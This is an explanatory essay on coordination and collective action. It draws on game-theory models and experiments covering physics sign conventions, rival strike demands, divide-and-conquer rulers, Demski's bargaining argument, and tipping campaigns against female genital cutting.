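Links between the groups probably helped because they let people see early that others disagreed. Students with many neighbours from the other group experimented sooner with the colour they liked less. People may also seek out such links when they can. In a similar colour game, *Humans strategically avoid connecting to others who agree* let some players choose whose choices they saw or who could see theirs, and found that they preferred not to connect to players who agreed with them. Links between a few prominent people may not be enough, though. *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* varied the distance between the leaders of two factions from one to four steps in 16-player games.

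### A sign convention in physics

Physicists have been split between two sign conventions in relativity for decades. Time and space contribute to the distance between two events with opposite signs, and physicists can choose which gets the plus sign. The "mostly minus" convention gives it to time, and the "mostly plus" convention gives it to the three dimensions of space. Both lead to the same predictions, but anyone who combines results from papers with different conventions has to keep track of the signs.

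Gautheron (2025), in *Dilemmas and trade-offs in the diffusion of conventions*, identified the convention used in 22,500 papers from four areas of physics. The more common convention varied from area to area. In solo papers, where no coauthor had a say, most authors used the same convention nearly every time, even when they wrote for a different area.

The study could determine the preferences of 2,277 authors. About two thirds of collaborating pairs shared a preference, weighting pairs by how much they worked together, compared with about 55 per cent if preferences had been assigned at random. This corresponds to an average alignment of 0.32, on a scale where 1 means that all pairs agree and 0 means that half do.

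An author's research area predicted their preference much better than their collaborators did. Area alone predicted it correctly 67.7 per cent of the time, and adding information about co-authors and citations raised this only to 70.2 per cent. For about 7 per cent of authors, the influence of the people around them outweighed that of their area.

This resembles the split in the Language Game, in that most physicists work among people who share their convention. Some of the preferences also have a practical basis. For example, the mostly minus convention avoids an extra minus sign in calculations of the time that a moving clock records. Physicists who do different calculations can therefore prefer different conventions for good reasons, and collaborations between them have the structure of a battle of the sexes.

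But the preferences in Neary's game are fixed from the start, while physicists acquire theirs. A physicist who has used either convention for years will find it hard to switch. Gautheron compared several explanations of how the preferences arise. Learning only from shared sources such as textbooks could not explain the agreement between collaborators. The data slightly favoured an explanation in which some authors copy their first co-author and the rest follow the convention of their area. The groups may therefore disagree partly because they are already split, and a group that had happened to start with the other convention might now defend it just as firmly.

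A joint paper normally has to use one convention, so co-authors who prefer different ones must choose between them. Gautheron found 214 papers whose authors had shown conflicting preferences in their solo work, nearly all of them with two or three authors. One author's preference usually decided the convention, even when there were three authors and they could have taken a vote. In papers with two authors, the last author, usually the senior one, was more likely to prevail than the first author, who usually does more of the work. Physicists can settle the question one paper at a time, and an author who gave way can return to their preferred convention in their next solo paper.

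## When people agree to act but not on what to do

Many real groups have to decide both whether to act and which of several rival actions to take. Workers who disagree about what to strike for may get nothing, because neither side is large enough to win without the other, whereas two physicists who prefer different sign conventions can each go on publishing alone. Granovetter's model includes only the first decision, since people can join or stay out of a single action, and the Language Game includes only the second, since everyone must choose one of two conventions.

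### One workforce, two demands

In a hypothetical group of 100 workers, 50 most want higher pay (demand A) and 50 most want shorter hours (demand B). A strike for either demand succeeds if at least 60 workers join it. Each worker can strike for A, strike for B or keep working.

| What the worker does | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Joins a successful strike for their favourite demand** | 3 |
| **Joins a successful strike for the other demand** | 2 |
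| **Keeps working** | 0 |
| **Joins a strike that fails** | −1 |

If everyone strikes for their favourite demand, all 100 workers walk out, but each strike has only 50 people and both fail. Everyone loses 1. A worker who moved to the other strike would only bring it to 51, which is still too few, so each worker does better by going back to work. Soon nobody is striking. Yet every worker would have preferred winning either demand to winning nothing, since even those who gave up their favourite would have got 2.

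If nobody chooses at random, the game has three equilibria: everyone strikes for A, everyone strikes for B, or nobody strikes. A split could last in the Language Game because people still matched with members of their own group, but here it earns nobody anything, so the workers fall back to the status quo.

A threshold model with two options misses the problem because each worker in it compares total turnout with a single threshold. When both strikes failed, total turnout was 100 per cent, enough to meet even a very cautious worker's threshold. The workers needed to know how many people were striking for each demand.

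The clash arises only if neither side has 60 members. If 60 workers favoured A and 40 favoured B, the strike for A would succeed without B's supporters, who would then join it for a payoff of 2. With 50 on each side, ten people have to switch for a strike to succeed. If ten supporters of B strike for A, that strike reaches 60 and the remaining 40 do best to join it. But if ten people on each side switch at the same time, each strike still has 50.

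Now suppose that winning becomes more valuable, so that a successful strike pays 6 to those who favoured its demand and 5 to the others. Everyone has more to gain, but if all of them back their favourites, both strikes still fail. Let p be the chance that a strike for A succeeds if a particular supporter of B joins it, and q the same chance for a strike for B. Under the original payoffs, this worker expects 3p − 1 from striking for A and 4q − 1 from striking for B, so giving way is better only if:

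p > (4/3) × q

With the higher payoffs, the condition becomes p > (7/6) × q. The worker is slightly more willing to give way, but one who thinks the two strikes have equal chances will still back their favourite. If everyone thinks this, the workers split 50 against 50.

Settling on one demand removes the clash without raising any pay-offs. If the workers agree to strike for A or not at all, a supporter of B chooses between a pay-off of 2 and a pay-off of 0. If they toss a coin to pick the demand, each side's expected pay-off from a successful strike is 2.5.

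Workers who have settled on A may still be afraid of striking alone. A worker who walks out with fewer than 59 others loses 1, so the workforce can remain at work indefinitely. A supporter of A will strike for it only if the chance of success is above one in four, and a supporter of B only if it is above one in three. The higher payoffs help here by lowering these figures to one in seven and one in six. An employer who saw a strike become more likely after the stakes rose would have reason to think that fear had been holding the workers back more than disagreement had.

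### Settling on one demand

Workers who cannot meet or vote might all back whichever demand stands out, known as a focal point. Crawford and colleagues tested how well focal points work when players' interests differ slightly. In one version, two players each earned $5 if they chose the same label, X or Y. About 76 per cent of people chose X, so two randomly chosen players would match 64 per cent of the time. In another version, one player earned 10 cents more if they matched on X, and the other earned 10 cents more if they matched on Y. The expected rate of matching fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected if both players tossed coins.

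When the payoffs differed by only 10 cents, most players chose the label that paid the other person more, so pairs often failed to match because both players gave way, like the ten workers on each side who change strikes at once. When the difference was $1 or $5, most players chose the label that paid them more, and pairs still matched only 46 or 47 per cent of the time. Unlike most workers, these players could not talk or try again, but the results suggest that a group should not rely on an obvious choice to settle even a trivial disagreement.

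People in a crowd can at least argue with one another. The sociologist Richard Berk analysed such arguments in a 1974 game-theoretic account of a riot, which divided the crowd into militants and moderates. As Granovetter describes Berk's account, crowd members try to change how others see the payoffs of various outcomes before a riot. A riot is likely to start only after enough of them have reached "parallel assessments which make action for all a good bet".

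Granovetter admired the analysis but objected that two types could hardly capture the range of people in a crowd, and that Berk had everyone decide at the same time. Berk therefore had to explain the whole riot by what happened before it began, and could not account for a riot that changed as it grew. Simultaneous decisions also required the crowd to agree before acting. This made Berk's account resemble a theory Granovetter was arguing against, that crowds act on newly formed shared norms. Berk had presented his approach as a way to explain where such norms come from.

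The objection is good when the action is already fixed, because people can join a riot one by one without agreeing that rioting is a good idea. It is weaker when a crowd must choose between storming a building and marching past it, because a person may have a low threshold for one and a high threshold for the other. Someone has to propose an action before anyone can count how many people have joined it. Berk's bargaining and Granovetter's cascade could therefore describe successive stages of the same event.

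Granovetter's emphasis on sequence also suggests a way for the 100 workers to choose between A and B. They could sign public, binding pledges one at a time. Once 41 people have pledged to strike for A, at most 59 can strike for B, so B cannot succeed. Each remaining worker is then better off joining the strike for A, provided that enough others will too. But each side may rush to reach 41 first. If both reach 41, only 18 workers are left to sign, and neither strike can have more than 59 people.

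### Movements that compete for the same people

Permanent commitments also drive the results of a model with many rival movements. In *Competitive Social Mobilization in Threshold Models of Collective Action*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026) simulate a population in which everyone starts alone. People encounter one another's groups at random, and a person joins a group if its size is at least equal to their threshold. Nobody leaves after joining. In the main version, thresholds stay fixed, and the process ends when even the largest group is too small to attract anyone who is still alone.

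The share of people whose threshold is at most a fraction x of the population is x to the power of γ. A higher γ therefore means a more cautious population. The table gives the approximate size of the largest movement in a large population. The figures for γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.5 come from the curve that Ishikawa and Fontanari fitted to simulations of 64,000 people.

| γ | Share willing to join a movement with 1 per cent of the population | Share in the largest movement |
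|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100 per cent | Close to zero |
| **0.2** | 40 per cent | 41 per cent |
| **0.5** | 10 per cent | 86 per cent |
| **Just below 1** | Just over 1 per cent | Nearly everyone |
| **1 or more** | 1 per cent or less | Close to zero |

When γ is zero, people will join any group. They form groups that average 2.7 members, and half of the groups are pairs. Somewhat more cautious people wait for larger groups, so a movement that gets ahead attracts most of those who are still alone, and its rivals stop growing. When people are more cautious still, too few will join a small group for any movement to get started. At γ = 1, where thresholds are evenly spread, the largest movement's share of the population falls in proportion to one over the square root of population size. Fontanari had found the same pattern for riots with a lone instigator.

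A government that makes protest more dangerous could therefore unite an opposition that would otherwise have stayed divided. This may happen if the danger discourages people from joining minor movements but doesn't prevent a large one from forming. A little more danger might prevent the large movement too, but the government would have to know how much was enough.

The results change if people draw a new threshold every time they encounter a group. Ishikawa and Fontanari suggest that this fits social media, where someone's willingness to get involved can depend on their mood or the previous post. Everybody eventually joins a group. Up to a γ of about 1.5, people end up in many small groups, and above it one movement comes to dominate. The largest movement's share rises slowly with population size. When γ is 2, under the fitted formula, the largest movement includes about 69 per cent of a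 population of a million, although its share would approach 100 per cent in an unlimited population. In this version of the model, a government that fears a mass movement does better to encourage many small ones than to make people more cautious.

People in the model care only about a group's size, not its cause, so a fragmented opposition is weak evidence that its members want different things. They may have joined whichever small group they met first. The model also doesn't allow groups to merge, though real movements that share a goal often can. If their members have different goals, merging requires the same agreement that the 100 workers needed.

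### A ruler who gains from the disagreement

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) considered a case in which, unlike those so far, somebody benefits from the failure to agree. He argued that rulers respect their citizens' rights when it is in the rulers' own interest, because citizens would act together against a ruler who did not. But citizens may disagree about which acts are transgressions. If a ruler seizes one group's land, members of another group may see it as theft or as overdue reform, and their view may depend on whether they received any of the land.

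*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a version of the model with a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. Resistance succeeds only if both groups take part. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1, whether or not the resistance succeeds. The payoffs below are listed in the order ruler, group A, group B.

| What the ruler does | Neither group resists | Both groups resist |
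|---|---|---|
| **Respects both groups** | 6, 8, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Exploits group A** | 8, 2, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Exploits group B** | 8, 9, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |
| **Exploits both groups** | 12, 2, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

When the ruler exploits both groups, the groups face a stag hunt. Each gets 7 if both resist, 2 if neither does and 1 if it resists alone. Both prefer to resist together, so each needs only enough confidence that the other will resist.

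A ruler who exploits only A takes 3 from the proceeds and passes 1 of it to B. Group B then gets 9 by standing aside, 8 by resisting alone and 7 by resisting with A, so it does better to stand aside however confident it is that A will resist. Group A knows this and doesn't give up 1 by resisting alone. If the game is played only once, the ruler exploits A, B or both in equilibrium, and nobody resists. Respecting both groups would produce the largest total, 22, but is not an equilibrium. The total is 19 when the ruler exploits one group and 16 when the ruler exploits both.

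Weingast showed that respect for both groups can last if the game continues. Each group resists any transgression, including one against the other group, for as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever stands aside, the ruler exploits both from then on and neither resists. By standing aside once while the ruler exploits A, group B gains 2, because it gets 9 instead of 7. It then loses 6 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 8. If the chance of another round is always δ, the expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so B does better to resist if:

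6 × δ/(1 − δ) > 2, which simplifies to δ > 1/4

Repetition does not guarantee this outcome, because there is also an equilibrium in which the ruler exploits A in every round and nobody resists. Group B prefers that equilibrium, which gives it 9 each round instead of 8, while A much prefers the one in which the ruler respects both. The citizens disagree about which stable outcome to uphold, as the workers disagreed about the demand, and the ruler has a strong incentive to keep them divided.

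A constitution or a pact between the groups can serve as a focal point for resistance. It publicly lists the acts a ruler may not commit, so each group knows what the other will treat as a transgression. Group B no longer has to guess whether A would come to its aid over a censored newspaper or only over a confiscated farm. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe the 1997 model as formalizing the idea that constitutions are self-enforcing pacts among diverse citizens. In their own model of law, ordinary people punish offenders, for instance by refusing to deal with them. These people need a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and the model predicts that an institution can supply one only if its rules have qualities such as clarity, stability and openness.

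Publishing the rules does not change the payoffs in the table. Group B can still get 9 by standing aside, so a constitution protects A only if B expects that it will lose protection later if it breaks the pact now. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* reflects this in its two requirements for a self-enforcing constitution. The constitution must set publicly clear limits on the ruler, and both the ruler and the citizens must gain from the bargain. In the table, a ruler who expects joint resistance gains by respecting both groups, which yields 6, while exploiting either yields nothing.

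Weingast applied the model to England's Glorious Revolution. James II lost the throne in 1688 after antagonising both rival parties, the Whigs and the Tories, and the Declaration of Rights then listed specific things a monarch could no longer do. This fits the model fairly well, since the parties first acted together when the king threatened both of them, and wrote down the limits while they still agreed.

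### Divide and conquer in the laboratory

Cason and Mui had 522 students at Purdue and Monash universities play this game for money. Each group of three had one ruler and two citizens, although the instructions used neutral labels. In some versions the computer formed new groups after every round, and in others the same three people stayed together. In half of the versions, each citizen could send the other a private message after seeing what the ruler had done. Citizens could state only whether they intended to resist, and the message was not binding.

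The table covers the rounds after the first 20. Joint resistance is the percentage of attempts to exploit one citizen that both citizens resisted.

| | Ruler exploits someone, no messages | Ruler exploits someone, messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New groups every round** | 92.5 | 75.3 | 7.1 | 14.8 |
| **Same group for 8 rounds** | 79.8 | 60.1 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
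| **Same group, 1 in 8 chance of ending each round** | 87.9 | 53.2 | 9.5 | 26.9 |
| **Same group for 50 rounds** | 67.4 | 44.3 | 14.0 | 22.4 |

Messages reduced exploitation in every version, by 17 to 35 percentage points. Repetition alone reduced it less than Weingast's equilibrium might suggest, and where the game had no fixed end, the reduction was too small to distinguish from chance. Results also differed greatly between sessions, with the rate of joint resistance ranging from zero to 89 per cent among those with messages and 50-round groups.

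Some rulers tried to exploit both citizens early on, and they met joint resistance 69 per cent of the time. Rulers soon learned to avoid this, and after the first ten rounds more than 95 per cent of their transgressions were against only one citizen. Citizens often acted together when they had a common interest, but seldom did when one was profiting from the other's loss. The comparison is imperfect, because players in the early rounds were still learning and some of them could send messages.

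If people cared only about their own earnings, the messages should have made no difference when groups changed every round, because a citizen who benefits from exploitation would have no reason to keep a promise to resist it. But some people dislike the ruler's actions enough to give up money to stop them, if the other citizen will join them. Their problem is that the victim can't tell them apart from people who are content to take the money.

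The messages helped with this. Across all the versions, joint resistance never occurred in the 461 cases when neither citizen had signalled an intention to resist. It occurred 2 per cent of the time when only the victim had signalled, 19 per cent when only the beneficiary had and 59 per cent when both had. A victim's message reveals little, because victims nearly always want help. A beneficiary's message reveals more, because the beneficiary could have kept quiet and taken the extra payment. In a stag hunt the players have to convince each other that they will turn up, whereas here the beneficiary also has to convince the victim that they both want the same outcome.

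Repetition could help citizens, but rulers could use it too. In nine of the eight-round games where the ruler exploited someone in at least six rounds, only the beneficiary resisted in the first round. In eight of those nine, the ruler then made that person the next victim. A beneficiary who objects to exploitation therefore risks losing the ruler's favour before learning whether the other citizen would return the help. Resistance was still worth attempting. In 30 of the eight-round games, the ruler tried exploitation at least once and later gave it up, and a beneficiary had resisted in 26 of those.

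To test whether fear of retaliation was holding beneficiaries back, Cason and Mui ran another version of the eight-round game in which the citizens' labels changed at random every round, so the ruler could not tell who had resisted before. Without messages, resistance by beneficiaries rose from 13 to 30 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. This is good evidence that many beneficiaries had wanted to resist but were afraid to. Some of what looks like a conflict of interest between subgroups may therefore be fear of the ruler who divided them.

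The effect of messages also depends on who can read them. In an earlier experiment with one-off encounters, messages raised the share of rounds in which rulers respected both citizens from 7 per cent to between 25 and 37 per cent, depending on whether the citizens wrote before or after the ruler acted (Cason and Mui, 2007, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game*). When rulers could see the messages, citizens changed what they wrote, and rulers used the messages to choose a victim.

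In most of these experiments, players could communicate only by choosing between two fixed messages. When Cason and Mui (2015) let citizens write whatever they liked, successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent. Free conversation may let people give reasons and appeal to fairness, which could matter more to a reluctant beneficiary than a bare statement of intent. Another experiment, *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015), replaced each individual player with a group that decided together. Rates of exploitation and resistance stayed the same, and communication still helped.

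The beneficiary in this game gives up only 2 by joining a successful resistance. If a ruler offered a larger share, few people might refuse it, even if they could communicate with each other. Employers sometimes face a similar choice. Cason and Mui mention American airlines that used bankruptcy proceedings to impose concessions on particular unions. Some of the unions responded by forming Airline Workers United, which spans several airlines and occupations, to make it harder for the companies to deal with them one at a time.

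### How common is the problem?

Abram Demski argues in the essay *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* that the usual obstacle to collective action is disagreement over which outcome to choose. Demski points out that most real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated. Repetition can turn them into stag hunts, as in Skyrms's example, but it also makes many other arrangements stable.

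Suppose Alice and Bob get 2 each when both cooperate and 1 each when both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Alice could announce that she will cooperate two thirds of the time, that she expects Bob to cooperate always, and that she will defect forever if he doesn't. Alice would then average 2⅓ and Bob 1⅓. Bob would resent this but could still accept it, because permanent defection would give him only 1. Bob could make the same threat in reverse. If both make the threat and neither backs down, both defect forever and get 1 each.

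Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. Demski concludes that there are usually several stags to hunt, that different hunters prefer different ones, and that each can hunt rabbit instead. The two-demand strike has the same structure. On this view, most collective action problems are really bargaining problems, and once people agree on a solution, social norms or governments can generally enforce it.

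Demski also explains why people might turn down an agreement that would benefit all of them. Striking for A rather than not striking makes every worker better off. Once they have won A, however, a move to B would make A's supporters worse off, so they would block it. B's supporters may therefore hold out now, while they still have something to bargain with. People who accept every improvement will get poor deals, but they may get no deal at all if they reject everything but the best. Demski suggests that each side keep its own standard of fairness but cooperate partially with offers that fall somewhat short of it. The sides then lose less if their standards are close together.

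A reviewer of Demski's essay checked its claim against five textbook examples of the prisoner's dilemma. Climate negotiations, personal relationships and the Cold War arms race all seemed to fit. At the Glasgow climate talks, for instance, a late change to the wording on coal favoured some countries over others, so the countries were bargaining over who would bear more of the cost. Advertising did not fit, because the law restricts what rival companies may say to one another, so they can hardly negotiate a joint reduction. Doping in sport fitted only in part. An individual athlete faces a prisoner's dilemma with a referee, but the sports bodies that set up the referee have to bargain over the rules. The reviewer scored the claim four out of five and counted this as a success for Demski.

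Five examples can't establish what is true of most cases, and the scoring was generous. The folk theorem shows that many agreements would be stable, but not that people fail to act because they can't choose between them. In some groups, one arrangement, such as an equal split, seems fair to everyone, which leaves only the hunters' problem of trusting each other to turn up. Demski grants that the symmetrical prisoner's dilemma has such an arrangement but doubts that many real situations are so even. Cason and Mui's experiment gives the argument some support, since exploitation stayed common with repetition alone and fell most when people could tell each other what they wanted.

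For cases that don't obviously repeat, the reviewer also suggested acting in stages. Two countries giving up their nuclear weapons, for example, can each dismantle a few and check that the other has done the same before continuing. This makes going first much less dangerous, but the two governments still have to agree on how many of one side's missiles are worth one of the other's bombers.

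## Tipping campaigns in divided populations

A government or charity that wants to end a custom can rarely persuade everyone itself, but threshold models suggest that it may not have to. If a campaign persuades enough people directly, others will follow their example, and the campaign can stop long before everyone has changed. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, call the change among these followers a spillover. Spillovers save money, and they may also reduce resentment, because most people would be following their neighbours rather than an outside agency.

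The main example is female genital cutting, which has no medical benefit and can cause lifelong harm. About three million girls are at risk of it each year, too many for any campaign to visit all their families. If every family had the same threshold, say 40 per cent, a campaign that persuaded slightly more than 40 per cent of families to stop would end the practice.

But families disagree about cutting. Some worry about the health risks and would prefer that no family cut its daughters. Others believe that cutting makes girls into moral women and would prefer that every family did it. Both may want to do as their neighbours do, yet need very different numbers of neighbours to stop before they will. A population like this may have no tipping point. In the name-matching experiments, by contrast, players had no reason to care which name won. Efferson and colleagues suspect that people are seldom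 this indifferent about harmful traditions, because those who found the alternative just as good would be fairly easy to persuade.

### Whom to persuade first

Suppose all 100 families in a village follow a harmful tradition. Thirty would give it up once 20 others had, forty would once 40 others had, and the last thirty would hold out until 90 others had. A campaign can reach 30 families, and any family it convinces gives up the tradition for good.

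If the campaign picks the 30 easiest families, those 30 stop but nobody follows, because the next 40 will stop only after 40 others have. If it picks the 30 hardest, the 30 easiest follow at once, bringing the total to 60, and then the middle 40 follow too. A random 30 would typically include 9 easy families, 12 from the middle and 9 hard ones. The other 21 easy families would follow, then the other 28 in the middle, and the spread would end at 79 families.

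The families that are hardest to convince may not listen, however. The last column of the table shows the results if the campaign convinces only a third of the hardest families it reaches, but all of the other families it reaches.

| Families the campaign reaches | Final number, if it convinces them all | Final number, if it convinces a third of the hardest |
|---|---|---|
| **30 easiest** | 30 | 30 |
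| **30 at random** | 79 | 73 |
| **30 hardest** | 100 | 10 |

Efferson and colleagues proved that the result in the middle column holds generally. When a campaign convinces everyone it reaches, targeting people at random produces at least as much spillover as targeting those easiest to persuade, and targeting the hardest produces at least as much as targeting at random. A campaign aimed at the easiest people reaches those who might have followed anyway and leaves the hardest to social influence. The assumption in the last column is realistic, since the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond to an earlier campaign in Sudan.

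The village is a favourable case, because the right 30 families were enough to start a cascade. Efferson and colleagues also simulated 121 different threshold distributions, with campaigns that reached between 10 and 50 per cent of the population. The original distribution mattered far more than anything the campaign did. Spillovers were large when most thresholds were low, whomever the campaign reached, and small when most were high. The choice of target mattered mainly between these extremes. When the simulations made reluctant people harder to convince, the choice of target made almost no difference, although a bigger campaign still changed more people directly.

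Social networks are another reason to choose people at random. If people mostly know others who share their views, a change that starts among willing people may never spread to reluctant ones. A random sample puts a few converts in each social circle. Some clustering can help a very small campaign, because a few converts may win over their own circle first, but stronger clustering usually reduces the spillover.

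Campaigns often end up reaching the people who are easiest to persuade. Programmes against female genital cutting have traditionally worked with communities that were already sympathetic. Sometimes the audience selects itself. *Promotion of behavioural change for health in a heterogeneous population* gives the example of smokers who are uncomfortable with their habit and seek out anti-smoking messages.

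### Paying the willing or the reluctant

*Social tipping our way* (Efferson, Ehret and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on this choice. Groups of 12 played a coordination game in random pairs. Choosing # earned a player a personal bonus of x points, choosing @ earned 100 points, and a match added 100 points to either. Choosing @ therefore earned more when the share of others choosing it was above x/200. The bonuses ranged from 52 to 184 points, so the thresholds ranged from 26 to 92 per cent.

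Nearly every group settled on #. After 15 rounds, the researchers changed the payoffs of four or eight players, either those with the lowest thresholds or those with the highest. These players would now get 300 points for choosing @, whatever their partner did, and nothing for choosing #.

When the researchers targeted the four most willing players, each of the others could expect 4 of the 11 other players, or 36 per cent, to choose @. The most willing remaining player needed 58 per cent to switch. By the last round, 26 per cent of the untargeted players were choosing @, barely more than before. When the researchers targeted the four most reluctant players, 36 per cent was enough to switch the player with a threshold of 26 per cent. That switch was enough to bring over the next player, and about 80 per cent of the untargeted players ended up choosing @.

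The table gives the estimated spillover, which is the share of possible further change that took place. If φ is the share of players targeted and q is the final share choosing @, spillover equals (q − φ)/(1 − φ) when q is larger than φ. In the second experiment, the targeted players got only a bonus of 152 points for choosing @, so the three most reluctant still needed a few others to choose it too.

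| Players targeted | Strong incentive | Weaker incentive |
|---|---|---|
| **Four most willing** | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| **Four most reluctant** | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| **Eight most willing** | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| **Eight most reluctant** | 0.97 | 0.91 |

These estimates leave out the American groups, which scored about 0.12 lower in the second experiment. That difference could be due to chance. The 0.24 in the first row comes mostly from players who had been choosing @ all along.

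Targeting the eight most willing players worked better than the players' thresholds implied. The remaining four should have stayed with #, since the lowest threshold among them was 76 per cent and only 73 per cent of the others were sure to choose @. But if any one of the four had switched early, the other three would have followed, so a little of the randomness that Macy and Evtushenko studied could explain the result.

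In the first experiment, the groups that failed to tip after a small intervention earned more than those that tipped. Players in the failed groups kept mismatching, but the eight untargeted players were those who most liked #, with bonuses for choosing it that averaged 148 points. If all eight kept choosing #, each would match 7 of the 11 other players and earn about 211 points a round, compared with 200 if everyone chose @. Tipping a population can therefore make its members worse off by their own standards. This is a weak reason not to intervene against cutting, because the girls who are harmed don't make the decision.

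### When the choice carries a political label

Thresholds can also differ because a custom marks who belongs to which group. In 1956 a council of male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned female genital cutting. Many people saw the council as a tool of the colonial government. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. People defied the ban partly to assert a cultural identity under threat.

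Efferson and colleagues' 2020 paper includes a model of such a population. With probability β, a family looks at its own group and tends to do what most members do. Otherwise it looks at the other group and tends to do the opposite. When β is close to 1, abandonment can spread within each group. As β falls toward one half, spillovers shrink, and the groups may settle on opposite customs. This split is harder to undo than the one in the Language Game with 60 A members and 40 B members, who would still have liked to match each other, because here one group may keep a custom in response to the other dropping it. A mild wish to differ can still help a small campaign unsettle the old custom if people also conform strongly to their own group.

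Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022) tested how much a political label could interfere with tipping in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*. The experiment ran online from late October to mid-December 2020, around the US presidential election. The analysis covers 805 people in 68 groups. Each group began with 12 members, either all Democrats who liked Joe Biden and disliked Donald Trump or all Republicans who felt the opposite, apart from four Democrats who felt cold toward both. Participants did not know which party the others supported.

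In each round, players met in random pairs and chose one of two buttons. Each earned 200 points if they matched and 50 if they didn't, whichever button they chose. Players received their earnings from five random rounds, at a dollar per 100 points. After each round they saw what their partner and ten randomly chosen members of the group had done. The buttons showed @ and # in the neutral groups, and pictures of a triumphant Biden and a triumphant Trump in the partisan groups.

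The first phase lasted at least ten rounds and ended when 90 per cent of a group made the same choice, or after 20 rounds. The researchers then offered a random half of the group 350 points for choosing the other button, whatever their partners did. The targeted players could still earn 200 or 50 by staying with the old button. The other half kept their original payoffs. If everyone had switched, the targeted players would have gained and the others would have lost nothing.

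Every Republican group quickly settled on Trump, and every Democratic group on Biden. The neutral groups took longer, and some chose @ while others chose #. After the payoffs changed, players in the neutral groups immediately began switching to the alternative. Some players in the partisan groups also switched, but the shift stopped before everyone had switched. The table shows the percentage of players who chose the alternative in the last round of each phase.

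| | Before the payoffs changed | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral labels, targeted players** | 10 | 94 |
| **Neutral labels, other players** | 13 | 76 |
| **Partisan labels, targeted players** | 1 | 66 |
| **Partisan labels, other players** | 1 | 22 |

The average spillover was 0.69 in the neutral groups and −0.13 in the partisan groups. The negative value means that slightly fewer people chose the alternative than the researchers had targeted, though it is not distinguishable from zero. About 44 per cent of a partisan group chose one button and the rest chose the other, so a random pair would mismatch almost half the time, which is close to the worst possible rate.

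Since the monetary payoffs were identical, the labels must have caused the difference, either by changing what players wanted or by changing what they expected others to do. An untargeted player earned more by switching only once more than half of the 11 other players had switched. The six targeted players were just enough to reach that threshold if they all switched. In the partisan groups, only about two thirds of them did, so an untargeted player who cared only about money would usually have stayed. The untargeted players' choice to stay is therefore weak evidence of how they felt about the pictures.

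The targeted players had no such reason to stay, because the alternative paid them 350 points for certain and the old button could never pay more than 200. Yet 34 per cent of targeted players in the partisan groups kept to the old button, compared with 6 per cent in the neutral groups. A few may have stayed out of kindness, since a player who gave up 150 points by staying would earn 150 more for a partner who also stayed. It is more likely that many disliked pressing a button that showed the other side winning.

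Ehret and colleagues found other signs that preferences mattered. In the partisan groups, players were less likely to switch the more they favoured one party over the other. The neutral groups showed no such pattern. The same was true of players whom the researchers had led, before the game, to see their party as more important to their identity.

The labels probably also changed expectations by giving players a focal point, which would explain why the partisan groups agreed so quickly. In an exploratory analysis, groups that settled faster also changed less later on, whichever labels they had. The labels most likely worked in both ways. Some targeted players probably refused to switch because of the picture, which kept the number of switchers too low for the others to gain by joining them.

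News organisations called the election for Biden on 7 November, partway through the study. Republican groups kept choosing Trump, and the researchers found no overall change in how readily players switched.

Each partisan group contained supporters of only one party, and its members started with the same favourite picture. They began to disagree when the researchers offered half of them money to give it up, because some valued the picture more than the money and others didn't. The experiment therefore does not show Democrats and Republicans failing to agree with each other.

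### The dispute over female genital cutting

The idea of tipping whole communities out of genital cutting goes back to the political scientist Gerry Mackie, who in 1996 compared the practice with foot binding in China. Foot binding lasted for centuries and then disappeared within a generation. Mackie treated both practices as conventions of the marriage market. A family that stopped alone risked leaving its daughters without husbands, but families that stopped together could marry their children to one another.

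A simple version of the model has two kinds of family. One kind cuts its daughters and wants cut wives for its sons, and the other does neither. A marriage is worth b but succeeds only between families of the same kind, and cutting costs c. If a share x of families cut, a cutting family can expect bx − c and a non-cutting family b(1 − x). Cutting is the better choice if:

x > (b + c)/(2b)

If a marriage adds 10 to a family's payoff and cutting subtracts 2, every family does best to cut when more than 60 per cent of families do, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. Every family's threshold for stopping is therefore 40 per cent, as in the earlier example. Development agencies have spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this reasoning. Their workers recruit families one by one, then hold a public festival where the families declare together that they have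 stopped.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, pointed out that nobody had clearly shown cutting to be a coordination norm. If it is one, nearly every family in a community should cut or nearly none should. Communities ranked by cutting rate should then show a sharp jump from low rates to high ones.

The researchers looked for the jump in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents might not answer truthfully, so they studied about 2,300 girls starting primary school. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the girls' feet, and doctors asked each girl during the usual school medical examination whether she had been "purified", the local word for being cut.

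One community had a rate of 100 per cent. The rates in the other 44 were spread between the extremes with no jump, and families that cut lived next door to families that didn't. A statistical model with a separate rate for each community fitted the data far better than one with only two kinds of community.

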